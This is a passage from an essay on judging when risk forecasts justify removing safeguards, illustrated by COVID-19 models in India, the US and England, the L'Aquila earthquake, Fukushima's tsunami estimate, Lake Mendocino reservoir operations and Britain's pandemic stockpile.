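Gautam Menon, a physicist at Ashoka University who had criticised the supermodel since October, told Open (*Indian super model to predict Covid spread lacked clarity*) that the model's main failure was overestimating past infections, and that no model could have predicted a random mutation. A forecaster can still say what would make the forecast fail. An epidemiologist quoted in The Hindu (2021) on 27 February said that a second wave worse than the first could come only from new variants, especially ones that evade immunity, and that India had seen no sign of this yet. There was also a precedent in the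 Brazilian city of Manaus, which had another surge in January even though researchers had estimated that three-quarters of its people had been infected by October 2020.

The same model did well over shorter periods. At the end of April, Agrawal predicted that the weekly average would peak at about 390,000 cases a day between 4 and 8 May, which was very nearly right. The SUTRA paper lists other successes, such as predicting the height and timing of Britain's Delta peak ten days ahead. Its authors chose the examples, so the list is weak evidence of how often the model's forecasts were right. Still, it suggests that the model could forecast perhaps ten days ahead once conditions had settled. The model also had one American success at more than a month, but nothing in the record supported a ten-week forecast.

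### The warnings, and the government's defence

The government had another group of advisers, INSACOG, a consortium of ten laboratories it had set up in December 2020 to look for dangerous variants. A Reuters investigation, published in Dawn as *Scientists say India govt ignored warnings amid coronavirus surge* (2021), found that INSACOG told the health ministry's disease control centre before 10 March that infections could rise quickly in parts of the country. The new variant was in 15 to 20 per cent of samples from Maharashtra, the worst-hit state. A draft press statement said its mutations were of "high concern", but the ministry left out those words when it published the findings on 24 March. Election rallies continued, as did the Kumbh Mela, a religious festival that millions attended.

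Officials dispute this account. Renu Swarup, the head of the department leading INSACOG, objected to the word "warning" and said she had seen no report predicting that numbers would rise exponentially. Both accounts may be true, because INSACOG could have described a dangerous variant without forecasting how many people would catch it. Saumitra Das, a member of INSACOG, told Reuters there was no point blaming the government. Some scientists said the surge was much larger than anyone had expected.

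Vidyasagar's defence is harder to accept. In ThePrint's *Told Modi govt in March second Covid wave afoot*, he said that the committee had given informal warnings from the first week of March and had predicted a peak in mid-May. In the joint statement he signed a few days later, he and his co-signatories called reports of a March warning incorrect and gave the predicted peak as April. In Scroll.in's *Coronavirus*, he said that the 2 April forecast had put the peak at 120,000 cases a day and admitted that this was "off by quite a bit", but said that the timing mattered more. Timing does matter, but so does height, because a hospital preparing for 120,000 cases a day will run out of oxygen at 400,000.

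It is unclear how much the supermodel influenced the government. Vidyasagar said that officials had asked for the committee's views only three or four times since July 2020, and an official called the model important but not decisive. According to The Wire, some scientists feared that the government had seized on the model because it matched what political leaders already believed. Nobody has shown that the authorities dismantled the Delhi hospital because of the model.

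Some officials prepared anyway. The Institute of Development Studies' *Indian government failed to prepare for deadly second Covid wave* (2021) describes a doctor turned local official in Nandurbar, a tribal district, who had three liquid oxygen plants installed in September 2020. The district had its own oxygen supply when the second wave came.

### IHME and the cubic fit

In the United States, the White House cited a model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. Its early versions fitted a bell-shaped curve to deaths, so a rapid decline after the peak was built into the method. In April 2020, the model predicted no American COVID-19 deaths after 21 June, according to SouthGATV's *An influential model projects coronavirus deaths will stop this summer*.

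IHME published a range with each forecast, so other researchers could test the forecasts against what happened. A forecaster who gives 95 per cent ranges expects the outcome to fall outside them about one time in twenty. The share of outcomes that fall inside is called the interval coverage. Even a short record can show that the ranges are too narrow. If the ranges are sound and the forecasts are independent, four or more misses in twenty will happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time.

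*Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared IHME's next-day forecasts with the deaths each state reported. Between 30 March and 2 April, deaths fell outside the 95 per cent range in 51 to 76 per cent of states, depending on the day. The ranges contained the reported deaths much more often in April, but mainly because IHME had widened them, and the central estimates were no more accurate. In early May, IHME narrowed the ranges again, and deaths fell outside them in 55 per cent of states on the first day tested.

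In *A Case Study in Model Failure?*, Chin, Samia and colleagues (2020) then tested four models on daily deaths in New York State. If the models' ranges had been right, each figure below would be about 5 per cent.

| Model | Forecasts tested | Deaths outside the 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| IHME, first version | Late March, 1 to 14 days ahead | 45.7% |
| IHME, April version | 3 April to 3 May | 26.0% |
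| IHME, May version | From 4 May | 47.4% |
| Youyang Gu, an independent modeller | Whole period | 31.1% |
| University of Texas | 1 day ahead | 14.6% |
| University of Texas | 14 days ahead | 67.5% |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | 1 day ahead | 40.0% |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | 14 days ahead | 9.1% |

The Texas model shows why a forecaster's record should be checked as far ahead as the decision requires. Judged only on its next-day forecasts, the model looked like the best of the group, but its two-week forecasts were wrong about two times in three. The Los Alamos model had the best coverage at longer range, but its first forecast came out on 16 April, after New York had made its main decisions.

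Good coverage is not enough, because a forecaster can achieve it by giving enormous ranges. IHME's April ranges for New York were between 300 and 2,000 deaths a day wide. A range that wide can easily include both risks high enough to justify keeping a safeguard and risks low enough to justify removing it. The reader therefore needs to check both that past ranges contained the actual outcomes as often as claimed and that the whole current range lies on one side of the break-even risk. Chin and colleagues also found that the sources for daily deaths disagreed substantially, so part of the apparent forecast error may come from the counts.

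IHME also overestimated demand. In late March, its ranges for the number of intensive care beds New York would use on 1 April were 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide, yet all were too high. By late April, however, it predicted that the state would need none by mid-May. Chin and colleagues argue that the expectation of overwhelmed hospitals caused harm, citing New York's discharge of over 4,500 COVID-19 patients to nursing homes under a directive of 25 March. IHME issued its first forecast that day, so the directive presumably relied on other projections.

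The White House's second source of optimism was a cubic curve that Kevin Hassett, an economist advising the president, had fitted to the death counts. The curve fell to almost zero by 15 May. Business Insider's *White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett created a baffling 'cubic model'* (2020) reports that he used a basic function in Excel. A cubic is a formula for a line with up to two bends. It contains nothing about infection, immunity or how people behave, so a good fit to past deaths is no reason to believe its projection for the next month. The Council of Economic Advisers said that the curve was only a way of making the data easier to see.

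Mother Jones' *Lying With Statistics, COVID-19 Edition* (2020) quotes a report that White House officials were relying on both IHME and the cubic model for decisions on reopening the economy. According to a report quoted in emptywheel's *Live and Let Die* (2020), the president was impatient to reopen and wanted data to justify it. If so, the push to reopen came more from the cost of staying closed than from the forecasts. State governors also made most of the decisions, and it is hard to say how many of them would have waited if the forecasts had been more pessimistic.

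Rival forecasts were available. The BMJ reported that a CDC presentation showed 3,000 deaths a day by 1 June. The National Memo's *Top Trump Adviser's Model Predicts Deaths at Zero by May 15* gives IHME's revised forecast for 15 May as 1,551 deaths. Well over 1,000 Americans a day were still dying in mid-May, and roughly 1,000 a day at the start of June. The cubic fit was far too low, but the CDC presentation's figure was about three times too high, so a president who believed the most alarming forecast would also have been misled. Menon's suggestion to combine projections from several groups would have helped here.

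IHME's April forecast was also unsuitable as a reason for reopening because it assumed that social distancing would last until the end of May and that something else would then prevent a resurgence. When states began to relax their rules earlier than that, IHME more than doubled its projection, to 147,000 deaths by August, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Reopening Too Soon Will Have Steep Economic Costs*. The Indian slides had a similar condition. In both countries, forecasters predicted that the danger would be small if people kept up their precautions, which is no evidence that they could safely stop. Justifying a stand-down requires a forecast of what will happen without the safeguard.

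### England and the pessimistic scenarios

England had the opposite experience twice in 2021. On 19 July the government removed most of its remaining legal restrictions. SPI-M-O, the government's modelling advisory group, had published central scenarios in which hospital admissions in England peaked at 1,000 to 2,000 a day. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, said on television that 100,000 cases a day were almost inevitable. Cases peaked at around half that number, in the same week as the reopening, and admissions stayed below 1,000 a day that summer.

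In December 2021 the Omicron variant was spreading fast. England already had "Plan B", which required masks in many indoor places, asked people to work from home and made some venues check for vaccination or a negative test. SPI-M-O's modelling indicated that without further measures hospital admissions would peak at 3,000 a day or more, and as high as 10,000 in some scenarios. Deaths in the scenarios peaked at 600 to 6,000 a day. Ministers decided not to add restrictions. Admissions peaked at a little over 2,000 a day and deaths averaged fewer than 300.

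If ministers had followed the scenarios, they would have closed businesses and kept families apart at Christmas to prevent a disaster that did not come. That would also have been an error, and it would have harmed people who had already lived through three lockdowns. The modellers' main difficulty was that nobody yet knew how severe Omicron was, and many of the runs assumed it was about as severe as Delta. On 23 December the UK Health Security Agency estimated that people with Omicron were 50 to 70 per cent less likely to need hospital admission than people with Delta.

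Many people saw the news and cancelled their plans, and the government sped up booster vaccinations, so the scenarios may have helped to prevent what they described. The outcome therefore doesn't prove that the warnings were useless. It also doesn't prove that ministers judged the risk well, since they may have been lucky.

SPI-M-O defended its work by saying it had produced scenarios, not forecasts. A forecast states what will probably happen, while a scenario describes what would happen if certain assumptions were true, however likely or unlikely they are. "If Omicron is as severe as Delta and people behave as they do now, admissions will reach 5,000 a day" can be correct even if Omicron turns out to be mild. Ferguson's remark about 100,000 cases was a forecast, and it was wrong. A scenario can be fairly tested against events only if its assumptions come true, so often nobody can test it.

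This distinction is sound, but scenarios give a decision-maker much less to go on than they appear to, because the cost-loss rule needs a probability and scenarios don't supply one. Suppose that extra restrictions are worth imposing only if admissions would otherwise exceed 4,000 a day, and that modellers show four scenarios, three of them above that level. The share of scenarios above 4,000 is not the probability of exceeding it, which might be only 10 per cent if the three bad scenarios all depend on an assumption that is probably false.

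The choice of scenarios can also bias the decision. In December 2021 the editor of *The Spectator* asked Graham Medley, who chaired SPI-M-O, why the group had not modelled a milder Omicron. Medley replied that modellers generally model what policy officials ask them to. Officials preparing for a crisis need to ask about bad outcomes so they know how many beds to find. But a minister who sees only those outcomes cannot tell whether the restrictions are needed, just as an Indian minister who remembered only the committee's main projection could not tell what would happen if people stopped taking precautions. Before scenarios are used to decide on a safeguard, somebody has to ask the modellers for the missing ones and for how likely each scenario is.

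## Allowing for the chance that the model is wrong

Reactor meltdowns and deadly earthquakes happen too rarely for forecasters to build up a track record like the COVID-19 modellers'. They have to reason from theory instead, and the third check is to ask what happens to the decision if that reasoning is wrong.

Physicists faced this question over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that critics feared might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who had co-written an analysis of the danger, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is one chance in a number with 40 zeros. Even careful physicists make mistakes far more often than that.

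Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain in *Probing the Improbable* that a risk calculation gives the probability of harm if its argument is sound. The overall probability of harm also depends on how likely the argument is to be flawed, and how likely harm is in that case.

### Adding the risk of a flaw

The formula is

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

where the vertical bar means "given that the model is". Suppose a model puts the yearly risk of a flood at 0.01 per cent. There is a 5 per cent chance that the model has a serious flaw, and if it has, the risk is 2 per cent. The total is

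0.01% × 0.95 + 2% × 0.05 = 0.0095% + 0.1% ≈ 0.11%

This is eleven times the model's figure, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the chance that the model is flawed. If the risk given a flaw is 10 per cent instead of 2, the total risk is about 0.51 per cent.

The flood barrier discussed earlier had a break-even risk of 0.25 per cent a year.

| Model's figure | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Total risk | Decision at a break-even risk of 0.25% |
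|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5% | 2% | 0.11% | Stand down |
| 0.01% | 5% | 10% | 0.51% | Keep |
| 0.0001% | 5% | 10% | 0.50% | Keep |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 0.11% | Stand down |

In the third row, the modellers have reduced their own figure a hundredfold, but the total has hardly changed. In the fourth, someone has checked the model well enough to cut the chance of a flaw to 1 per cent, and the owner can stand the barrier down. So once a model's figure is well below the break-even risk, money is better spent on checking the model than on refining it.

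Allowing for model error hardly changes moderate risk estimates. Ord and colleagues give the example of a risk that rises from 10 to 10.001 per cent. The same correction lowers very high estimates. Suppose a model gives a 95 per cent chance of disaster but has a 20 per cent chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5 per cent if it is flawed. The total risk is then 77 per cent. People who want to keep a safeguard because of an alarming model therefore have to make the same allowance as those who want to remove one because of a reassuring model.

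### Where the two extra numbers come from

The first number is the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues divide flaws into mistakes of theory, modelling and calculation. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was incomplete because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a contribution from lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

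Mistakes in calculation are the easiest to count. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of the drugs they give, and a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11 per cent of the statistical results. Journals retract far fewer papers. By one estimate, they would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent if every paper received the scrutiny that the top journals get. Many seriously flawed papers are never retracted, so the retraction rate is a minimum for the share of papers with serious flaws.

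Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. The safety case for an earlier American collider, the RHIC, used an argument of about 30 steps to put one of its risks below two in a billion a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one.

None of these rates transfers directly to a flood model or an epidemic model. The best source is the record of how often users of the same method later had to correct something basic. The 95 per cent ranges of some COVID-19 models missed a third or more of the outcomes, which suggests that 5 per cent is too low in some fields.

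The second number, the risk if the model is flawed, is harder to estimate. A reasonable starting point is the risk the owner would have assumed without the model. If similar rivers in the region flood about once in 50 years, that is 2 per cent a year. Using 10 per cent would require some reason to think this river floods more often than its neighbours.

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The RHIC ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety case. They repaired the argument and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original figure.

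Both numbers are guesses, as Ord and colleagues largely concede. They write that accurate values are highly unlikely to be available, and that few people would claim to know how dangerous the Large Hadron Collider would be if its safety case were wrong. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay comparing AI risk with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, argues that people who have to choose must still work with rough expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. Leaving out the second half of the formula amounts to guessing that the risk from a flaw is zero.

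The owner can also run the calculation backwards. With a 5 per cent chance that the model is flawed, the total risk reaches 0.25 per cent when the risk under a flawed model is about 4.8 per cent. The owner then needs only to judge whether the risk under a flawed model is above or below that figure. If the regional record points to 2 per cent, the owner can remove the barrier. If nobody can tell whether the risk is above or below 4.8 per cent, the forecast has not settled whether to remove it.

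The objection keeps some force, because anyone who wants to keep a safeguard forever can assume a high enough risk of disaster if the model is wrong. Ord and colleagues consider whether their argument would forbid dropping a pencil. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects a falling pencil with the end of the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster. Anyone who claims a high risk if the model is wrong should therefore have to describe a mechanism or point to similar cases. *Big Bang, Low Bar* instead answers that the probabilities of disaster people claim for AI are far from tiny, which helps only if those claims are well founded.

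A second argument that reaches the same conclusion by a different route can reduce the risk left by a possible flaw in the first. If two arguments each have a 5 per cent chance of a flaw, and the flaws are independent, both fail only 0.25 per cent of the time. If the risk when both fail is 10 per cent, the total risk in the flood example drops from 0.51 to about 0.035 per cent. The collider's safety analysis used three arguments in this way: black holes would decay almost at once, any stable ones would be unable to shed their electric charge, and any that were both stable and neutral would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this structure but thought the analysis should not be the final word.

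Real arguments are rarely fully independent. For example, two epidemic models that rely on the same bad antibody survey will both be wrong. Ord and colleagues also recommend having outsiders repeat the calculations and setting up a team whose job is to argue that the danger is real.

### How little a clean record proves

People who want to remove a safeguard often point out that nothing has ever gone wrong. If the yearly risk of a disaster is p, the chance of n years passing without one is (1 − p) to the power of n. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest yearly risk that would not make the clean record unlikely. This is the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval, and for small risks it is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

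| Clean years or trials | Highest risk still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 40 | about 7.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% |

The figure of 1,200 years given earlier for the flood barrier comes from the last row. Forty years, a whole career, is too short to rule out a risk 30 times the barrier's break-even figure.

The rule gives only an upper limit on the risk, and the true risk may be anywhere below it, including zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for people who monitor drug safety, notes that regulators require the rule and that it can make a side effect nobody saw in trials look more common than it is. Forty years without an event are therefore no argument for keeping the barrier. They don't settle whether to keep it, so the decision has to rest on something else.

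The trials also have to resemble the danger, and somebody has to be looking for failures. When a study claims that "no serious adverse effects were seen", *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, at how many patients, and for how long. Davis-Besse, an American nuclear plant, went years without an accident while acid ate a cavity into the reactor's lid. Watching a hundred barriers on one coast for twelve years gives 1,200 barrier-years of data, but one storm would strike them all, so the data count for little more than twelve barrier-years. Similarly, a developer who sees an AI model fail 100 attempts at one dangerous task has learned little about how it would do on other tasks.

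A clean record may prove almost nothing if a failure would have left no one to observe it. Physicists had argued that colliders must be safe because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years and the Earth is still here. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are.

### L'Aquila, 2009

Small earthquakes began shaking L'Aquila, a city in the mountains of central Italy, in October 2008, and more than 100 came in March 2009. Walls cracked, schools often closed, and an amateur seismologist named Giampaolo Giuliani alarmed residents by claiming that radon gas could reveal a coming earthquake. On the morning of 30 March, the regional civil protection office announced that it expected no more shocks, but a tremor of about magnitude 4 struck that afternoon.

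*Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) quotes a telephone call that Guido Bertolaso, head of the national Civil Protection Department, then made to Daniela Stati, the regional councillor responsible for civil protection. Bertolaso was angry about the announcement because nobody can promise there will be no earthquake. He said he was sending the country's best seismologists to L'Aquila as a "media move" to calm people. He told Stati they would say that a hundred magnitude 4 tremors were better than silence, because the tremors released energy, so the big one would never come.

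The arithmetic doesn't support him. An earthquake of magnitude 6.3, the size that later struck the city, releases about 2,800 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4. A hundred tremors of magnitude 4 would release less than 4 per cent as much energy as the larger earthquake.

The experts, members of the Major Risks Committee and invited colleagues, met for an hour on the evening of 31 March. They agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that stronger tremors were unlikely. Enzo Boschi, head of the national geophysics institute, called a large earthquake "improbable, although not impossible", according to the Geological Society. Franco Barberi, who chaired the meeting, saw no reason to treat small tremors as the sign of a large one. But he said that a big earthquake would come sooner or later, and that the only defence was to plan better and strengthen buildings. Afterwards he told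 a television reporter that such swarms of tremors very rarely lead to anything worse, but that nobody could rule out a stronger shock.

Local and national media broadcast a different interview. Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, said there was no danger, and that the scientific community kept confirming the situation was favourable because energy was discharging continuously. When the reporter suggested a glass of wine, he recommended a Montepulciano. The court that tried the case, the Tribunale di L'Aquila, established in its 2012 judgment that he gave this interview a few minutes before the experts met.

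*Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026), an economics paper on the earthquake's survivors, states that the public statements contradicted the committee's conclusions, but the evidence in the judgment is less favorable to the scientists. Stati testified that one of the experts said at the meeting that the small tremors were discharging energy, and that she remembered no one objecting. The draft minutes contain the same idea. The participants signed the official minutes only on 6 April, after the earthquake.

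Christian Del Pinto, a seismologist from the neighbouring region of Molise, had slipped into the meeting and disagreed with what he heard. The experts seemed to expect nothing much stronger than the previous day's magnitude 4 tremor. He told his manager by telephone that a week earlier the same reasoning would have set the limit at 2.8, the strongest tremor up to then. "If there's a five next week," he asked in effect, "what do we know?" He was objecting that the experts were still using a method that had failed the day before, not predicting an earthquake.

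The earthquake struck at 3.32 in the morning on 6 April and killed 309 people. Residents had protected themselves by spending the night outdoors or in a stronger building, and relatives complained to prosecutors that more people would have done so after a more serious warning. Officials could not sensibly have emptied the city for every swarm, since most swarms die out. But the experts spent most of the hour on the chance of an earthquake and very little on the buildings, although they had known for at least 20 years that many were weak. An earthquake was much more dangerous to somebody in a badly built house than to a neighbour in a sound one, so the same small probability could justify sleeping in the car for the first person but not the second.

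In October 2012 the court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Many scientists abroad saw the case as an attack on science, but Etienne and Palermo (2012) argued in *The L'Aquila earthquake case is not "science on trial"* that it concerned how officials reassure the public. The appeal court took a similar line in November 2014 when it cleared the six scientists, holding that their analysis was correct and that only the Civil Protection Department was responsible for what the public heard. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction but cut his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court confirmed both results in November 2015. The Italian news agency AGI (2016) reported Bertolaso's acquittal the following year.

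The families of seven students who died in one building sued the state. L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024) reports that an appeal court found the students had been "incautious" to stay indoors, so it refused the families compensation and ordered them to pay legal costs.

### Fukushima Daiichi, 2008 to 2011

At L'Aquila the authorities had a reassuring theory and promoted it. At Fukushima Daiichi, TEPCO had an alarming estimate and doubted it.

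TEPCO reviewed its tsunami defences after an earthquake damaged one of its other plants in 2007. Claims Journal's *Japan Court Acquits Utility Executives in Fukushima Disaster* (2023) reports that in March 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that a wave as high as 15.7 metres could hit the Fukushima plant. The estimate drew on a 2002 government evaluation of earthquake risks. TEPCO considered building defences but decided to ask civil engineers to study the estimation method first. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the backup generators, and the three reactors that had been running melted down.

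TEPCO had reason to doubt the 2002 evaluation, because experts disagreed about it and the plant had run for about forty years without a wave of that size. But by the rule of three, forty years without such a wave are compatible with a risk of up to 7.5 per cent a year. TEPCO's lower estimates also came from a model that might be wrong.

The formula shows how much the directors would have had to doubt the 2008 estimate to justify not building defences. Suppose defences would have cost 5 billion yen a year and prevented half of a loss of 13 trillion yen, roughly what a court later put the company's damage at. The break-even risk is then 5 ÷ 6,500, or about 0.08 per cent a year. Suppose also that the directors thought the estimate had only a one in five chance of being sound, and that a sound estimate meant one such wave every 200 years. The risk from that possibility alone is 0.2 × 0.5 per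 cent, or 0.1 per cent a year. On these invented but modest figures, the directors should have built the defences even if they thought the estimate was probably wrong.

TEPCO's request for more study was reasonable. Waiting for information is valuable when the safeguard stays in place, but TEPCO waited without one. It could have protected the backup generators while the engineers worked. Japan's parliamentary investigation commission concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made and that TEPCO and its regulators had put off safety measures they had reason to think necessary.

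The courts mostly took a different view. *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial* (Johnson, Fukurai and Hirayama, 2020) describes how panels of citizens forced a trial of three former executives after prosecutors declined to charge anyone. The case concerned 44 deaths, mainly of sick and elderly people evacuated from a hospital, and injuries to 13 others. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019 for lack of evidence, and the High Court agreed in January 2023. According to Newsday, the Supreme Court made the acquittals of Sakae Muto and Ichiro Takekuro final in March 2025, holding that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of that size. The third defendant, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died.

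The civil courts reached different conclusions. In June 2022 the Supreme Court rejected compensation claims by thousands of residents, calling the disaster unforeseeable while accepting that the experts' tsunami predictions were credible. A month later, in a shareholder lawsuit, a lower court found that better precautions could have prevented the disaster and ordered former executives to pay more than 13 trillion yen. The High Court reversed that order in June 2025. TerraDaily reports that, like the Supreme Court, it denied that the tsunami was predictable.

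These rulings do not show that leaving the plant undefended was a sound decision. A criminal court decides whether a particular person could have foreseen the disaster clearly enough to deserve punishment. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year is very unlikely to be enough for a conviction, but it can easily justify building a sea wall.

The judges' caution about hindsight deserves weight. Large companies receive many alarming estimates, most of which come to nothing, and after a disaster people remember the one that was right. Paying for defences against them all would waste a great deal of money. But for each estimate, a company can work out how sure it would have to be that the estimate was wrong for doing nothing to be cheaper. On the figures above, TEPCO's directors would have needed to be about 85 per cent sure.

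## Checking that the safeguard can be restored in time

Even a well-checked forecast can turn out wrong, so the fourth check is whether the safeguard could be back at work before the harm arrives. A stand-down passes if

forecast horizon > noticing + deciding + rebuilding + taking effect

with a margin to spare. The four terms on the right add up to the restoration time.

Suppose a town lends its flood pumps to a neighbour. The town needs half a day to spot a storm in the forecast and agree to recall the pumps, a day to fetch them and half a day to set them up. If storm forecasts are reliable three days ahead, the town can lend the pumps with a day to spare. But if the recall needs approval from a council that meets once a week, the town should keep the pumps at home, because approval could come too late.

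A short restoration time also makes the forecaster's job easier, because the town only needs to know whether it will flood in the next two days, not whether it will flood this year, which nobody can predict.

### Lake Mendocino

Lake Mendocino is a reservoir in northern California, behind a dam that the US Army Corps of Engineers completed in 1959. It stores drinking water and protects towns along the Russian River from floods. These purposes conflict because water saved for summer fills space that operators might need to hold back a winter flood.

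The Corps handled the conflict with a guide curve, which sets the most water the lake should hold on each day of the year. *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues, 2020) describes the curve in the 1986 operating manual. The limit was 68,400 acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres) from November to the end of February. It then rose to 111,000 acre-feet by 10 May and fell again in October. In midwinter this left 48,100 acre-feet of empty space below the spillway, which carries the overflow when the lake is full. If a storm pushed the lake above the curve, operators had to release the extra water as fast as they safely could, even if the forecast was dry for the next two weeks.

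The rule sometimes meant releasing water that was needed later. Storms brought plenty of water in December 2012, but almost no significant rain followed, and the lake fell steeply over the next two years. The lake had also lost more than half of the water it used to receive from the neighbouring Eel River. Local agencies wanted to know whether they could have kept some of the December water.

How much warning operators need depends on how fast they can release the extra water. Talbot and Yeates (2026), in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, estimate that the release takes two days. The water then takes one to three days to pass Guerneville, a town downstream that often floods. It has to pass before the storm arrives because it would make a flood worse, so operators need to see a dangerous storm three to five days ahead.

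Forecasters can usually do this. The big storms there are nearly all atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that can form across half the width of the Pacific. Jasperse and colleagues compared forecast and actual inflow to the lake between 2005 and 2017. Forecasts made one day ahead accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in daily inflow, and forecasts made five days ahead accounted for 53 per cent. Forecasts of the total inflow over five days accounted for 83 per cent, because a storm that came a day early or late no longer counted as an error.

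Two of their other results are less comforting. Forecasts of the largest storms tended to be too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. Forecasts of days without significant rain had a hit rate of 97 per cent, but a hit rate normally measures the share of dry days that forecasters called dry. It doesn't measure how often a storm followed a dry forecast, which is the error that would flood Guerneville.

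So if the water takes the full five days to clear, the forecasts leave hardly any spare time. The safety margin comes from limiting how much extra water the operators may hold, which in midwinter is at most 11,650 acre-feet, about a quarter of the flood space. If a storm surprised them and they released none of it, 36,450 acre-feet of flood space would still be empty. The worst forecast of a large storm that Jasperse and colleagues examined, in January 2008, was too low by an estimated 9,700 acre-feet over five days.

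### Six years of testing

A committee of federal, state and local agencies began work in 2014 and spent six years on the assessment. It compared the existing rules with four plans that used forecasts.

The most ambitious plan used no guide curve. Instead, it used an ensemble of about 60 possible river flows over the next 15 days. A computer program simulated each flow with the reservoir's gates shut and counted how many would push the lake above 111,000 acre-feet. If the share exceeded a preset limit, the program calculated how much water to release to bring the share down to that limit. Two hybrid plans used the same method but capped the extra water. The simplest plan used a single five-day forecast. It normally allowed 11,000 acre-feet of extra water, but returned to the old curve if forecasters expected an inflow of more than 15,000 acre-feet, and dropped 10,000 acre-feet below the curve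 if they expected more than 20,000.

| Plan | Use of forecasts | Median water stored on 10 May | Peak spill in a 1-in-100-year flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | None | – | – |
| Ensemble | 15-day ensemble, no guide curve | +27% | −61% |
| Hybrid | 15-day ensemble, extra water capped | +15% | −79% |
| Modified hybrid | As hybrid, but refilling starts on 15 February | +20% | −80% |
| Five-day | One forecast chooses among three curves | +18% | −61% |

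The engineers simulated each plan using the weather of 1985 to 2017 and the forecasts today's methods would have given at the time. They also tested the plans against eight artificial floods, made by scaling up four real storms to the size expected once in 200 or 500 years, and, separately, against two big storms in quick succession. They scored the plans on 16 measures, including flood damage, the number of people exposed, river flows for salmon, electricity generation and how often the lake would cut off a campground.

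All four plans stored more water and spilled less than the old rules did, because the old rules ignored forecasts of both storms and dry weather. Under the new plans, operators could draw the lake down below the old curve before a big storm. The expected yearly cost of flood damage fell slightly, from $15.2 million to $14.9 million, under the modified hybrid, which the committee preferred. Damage on one stretch of river rose slightly. These results would not reveal the effects of a forecasting failure unlike any between 1985 and 2017.

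The Corps also tried the hybrid plan on the real lake. The committee asked for permission on 1 November 2017 and got it exactly a year later. The first winter was wet. In February 2019 forecasters failed to predict that an atmospheric river would stall over the Russian River, so operators had less warning than they expected. They still managed the lake safely, but by the end of the season they had saved no extra water. The Corps was then reluctant to let the lake refill earlier in the spring, so the second trial kept almost the same rules.

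The 2020 water year, which ran from October 2019 to September 2020, was the third driest in 127 years. All three of the winter's atmospheric rivers came before mid-December, and February had no rain. By the end of winter the lake held 19 per cent more water than it would have under the old rules, a gain of more than 11,000 acre-feet.

The Corps approved a new manual on 8 October 2025, according to Talbot and Yeates. It lets operators store up to 11,650 acre-feet of extra water at their discretion, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025). RRFC's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations (FIRO)*, a local water district's page on the draft manual, describes a manual based on the five-day forecast rather than the ensemble. In the 2025 water year, operators emptied flood space five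 times because of forecasts.

This is a clear case of a forecast-driven stand-down, but the approach won't work at every dam. Talbot and Yeates report that forecasts of heavy rain are less reliable in the central and southeastern United States, where thunderstorms and tropical weather cause more of it. A dam there with the same five-day restoration time could fail the test. The approach also depends on continued funding for forecasts, which Jasperse and colleagues warn must now be as dependable as funding for the rain and river gauges that the old rules relied on.

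### Britain's pandemic stockpile

Governments that ran down their stocks of masks and gowns in the 2010s also expected to be able to replace them when needed. The value of the British health department's emergency stockpile fell from £831 million in 2013 to £506 million in March 2019. Those figures include medicines, so they don't show how many masks had gone, but later counts showed low stocks of protective equipment.

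*Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's findings on emergency buying, states that in October 2019 England held 22 per cent of its target for aprons and 24 per cent of its target for gloves. In January 2020 England had 3.8 million masks, of which officials expected only 1.3 million to be usable by April. Wales had no in-date high-grade FFP3 masks. The stockpile contained no gowns until February 2020, apart from a few in Northern Ireland.

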